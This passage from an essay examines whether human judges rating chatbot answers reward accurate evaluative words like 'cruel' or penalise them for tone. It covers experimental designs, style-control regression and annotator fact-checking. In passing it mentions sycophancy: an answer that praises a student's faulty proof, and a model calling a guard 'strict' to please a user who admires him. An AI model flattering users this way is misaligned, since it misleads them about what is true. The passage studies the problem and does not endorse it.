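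She can avoid this by changing the facts instead of the words. She could give each judge one of two records about a guard who withheld water from prisoners. In the first, he did it because he enjoyed watching them beg. In the second, the pipes had burst, the rules required rationing, and he refused to make exceptions. Both groups of judges would then choose between "The guard was cruel" and "The guard was strict."

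With the invented weights from before, and a tone of −1 for "cruel" and 0 for "strict", judges would choose "cruel" 55 per cent of the time after the first record and 14 per cent after the second. Judges who cared only about tone would choose it 31 per cent of the time after both. The difference between the two groups therefore shows whether the facts affect the choice of word, without requiring a neutral counterpart for "cruel". An inseparabilist can accept this test too, but she would reject dividing the result into a weight on accuracy and a weight on tone, because the condemnation in "cruel" may be exactly what the first record warrants.

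### Statistical control for style

Instead of writing matched pairs, researchers can measure a feature of style in existing answers and estimate its effect. They add a term to the formula,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + b × (s(A) − s(B)))),

where s might be an answer's length and b is how much judges favour longer answers. They fit r and b together and then rank answers by r alone. RM-Bench takes its choice of length and formatting from the "style control" of Chatbot Arena, a service that ranks language models by people's preferences.

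This correction assumes, as Frege did of tone, that style can vary without affecting the truth. The assumption is reasonable for the number of exclamation marks or bold phrases, both of which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* treats as possible sources of bias. It is risky for evaluative words. If s counted negative words, it would include "cruel" whether or not the guard was cruel. Accurate answers about torture probably contain more such words than evasive ones, so a correction for negative wording might remove some of the credit that judges gave for accuracy. If every accurate answer in the data were also harsh, the fit couldn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of harshness.

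### Checking facts before rating

Judges could also check each answer's claims before choosing one. Hosking and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that overall ratings were more closely related to particular errors among crowdworkers who had looked for those errors than among those who hadn't. But a quick check isn't enough. Crowdworkers told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google still reported far fewer errors than the researchers did. Hosking and colleagues suggest training a smaller group of annotators and giving them better incentives.

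Better checking would help most with answers like the one that praises the student's faulty proof. Such checking assumes that judges can state the important claims without the evaluation, as they would in the first field of the two-field scheme. This assumption is consistent with Hare's and Väyrynen's views, but if Kyle is right, a voting record and a diary aren't enough to establish whether the minister's retreat was cowardly.

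### When the evaluative word is accurate

All these remedies could go too far if developers assumed that the milder word is always more truthful. The guard in the earlier example withheld water because he enjoyed watching the prisoners beg. "Strict" is false because he wasn't enforcing a rule. "Harsh" is true but leaves open whether he had a good reason. "Cruel" is also true, and it rules out the most important misunderstanding, that he had a good reason.

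Reporting what the guard did and letting readers judge is often best when there is room for the details, particularly if the evidence is uncertain. But a user may have asked for a one-sentence summary, or may have asked whether the guard was cruel, which a list of facts doesn't answer. The list is also less neutral than it looks, because few readers would need to be told to condemn him after reading that he enjoyed watching people beg.

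Kyle, Väyrynen and the inseparabilists can all accept that "cruel" is the accurate word here. A writer could avoid it without losing accuracy only if a neutral counterpart were available, as Frege thought "dog" was for "cur".

The case is weaker for words such as "lewd" and "blasphemous", because people who agree on the facts may reject the values behind the words. A chatbot that calls a play blasphemous takes a side in a religious dispute, even if the play fits the description. It can instead report that many worshippers called the play blasphemous, which is accurate whatever the reader believes.

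Developers' published rules bear on this choice only indirectly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains root-level rules and defaults that users or developers can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists two relevant rules from an earlier version, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie". Someone who thinks that evaluations only express attitudes would take the first rule to exclude "cruel". Someone who thinks that cruelty is a fact about what the guard did could take both rules to support it. Anthropic's constitution discourages sycophancy, which gives a model a reason not to call the guard strict just to please a user who admires him, but doesn't settle whether to write "harsh" or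 "cruel".
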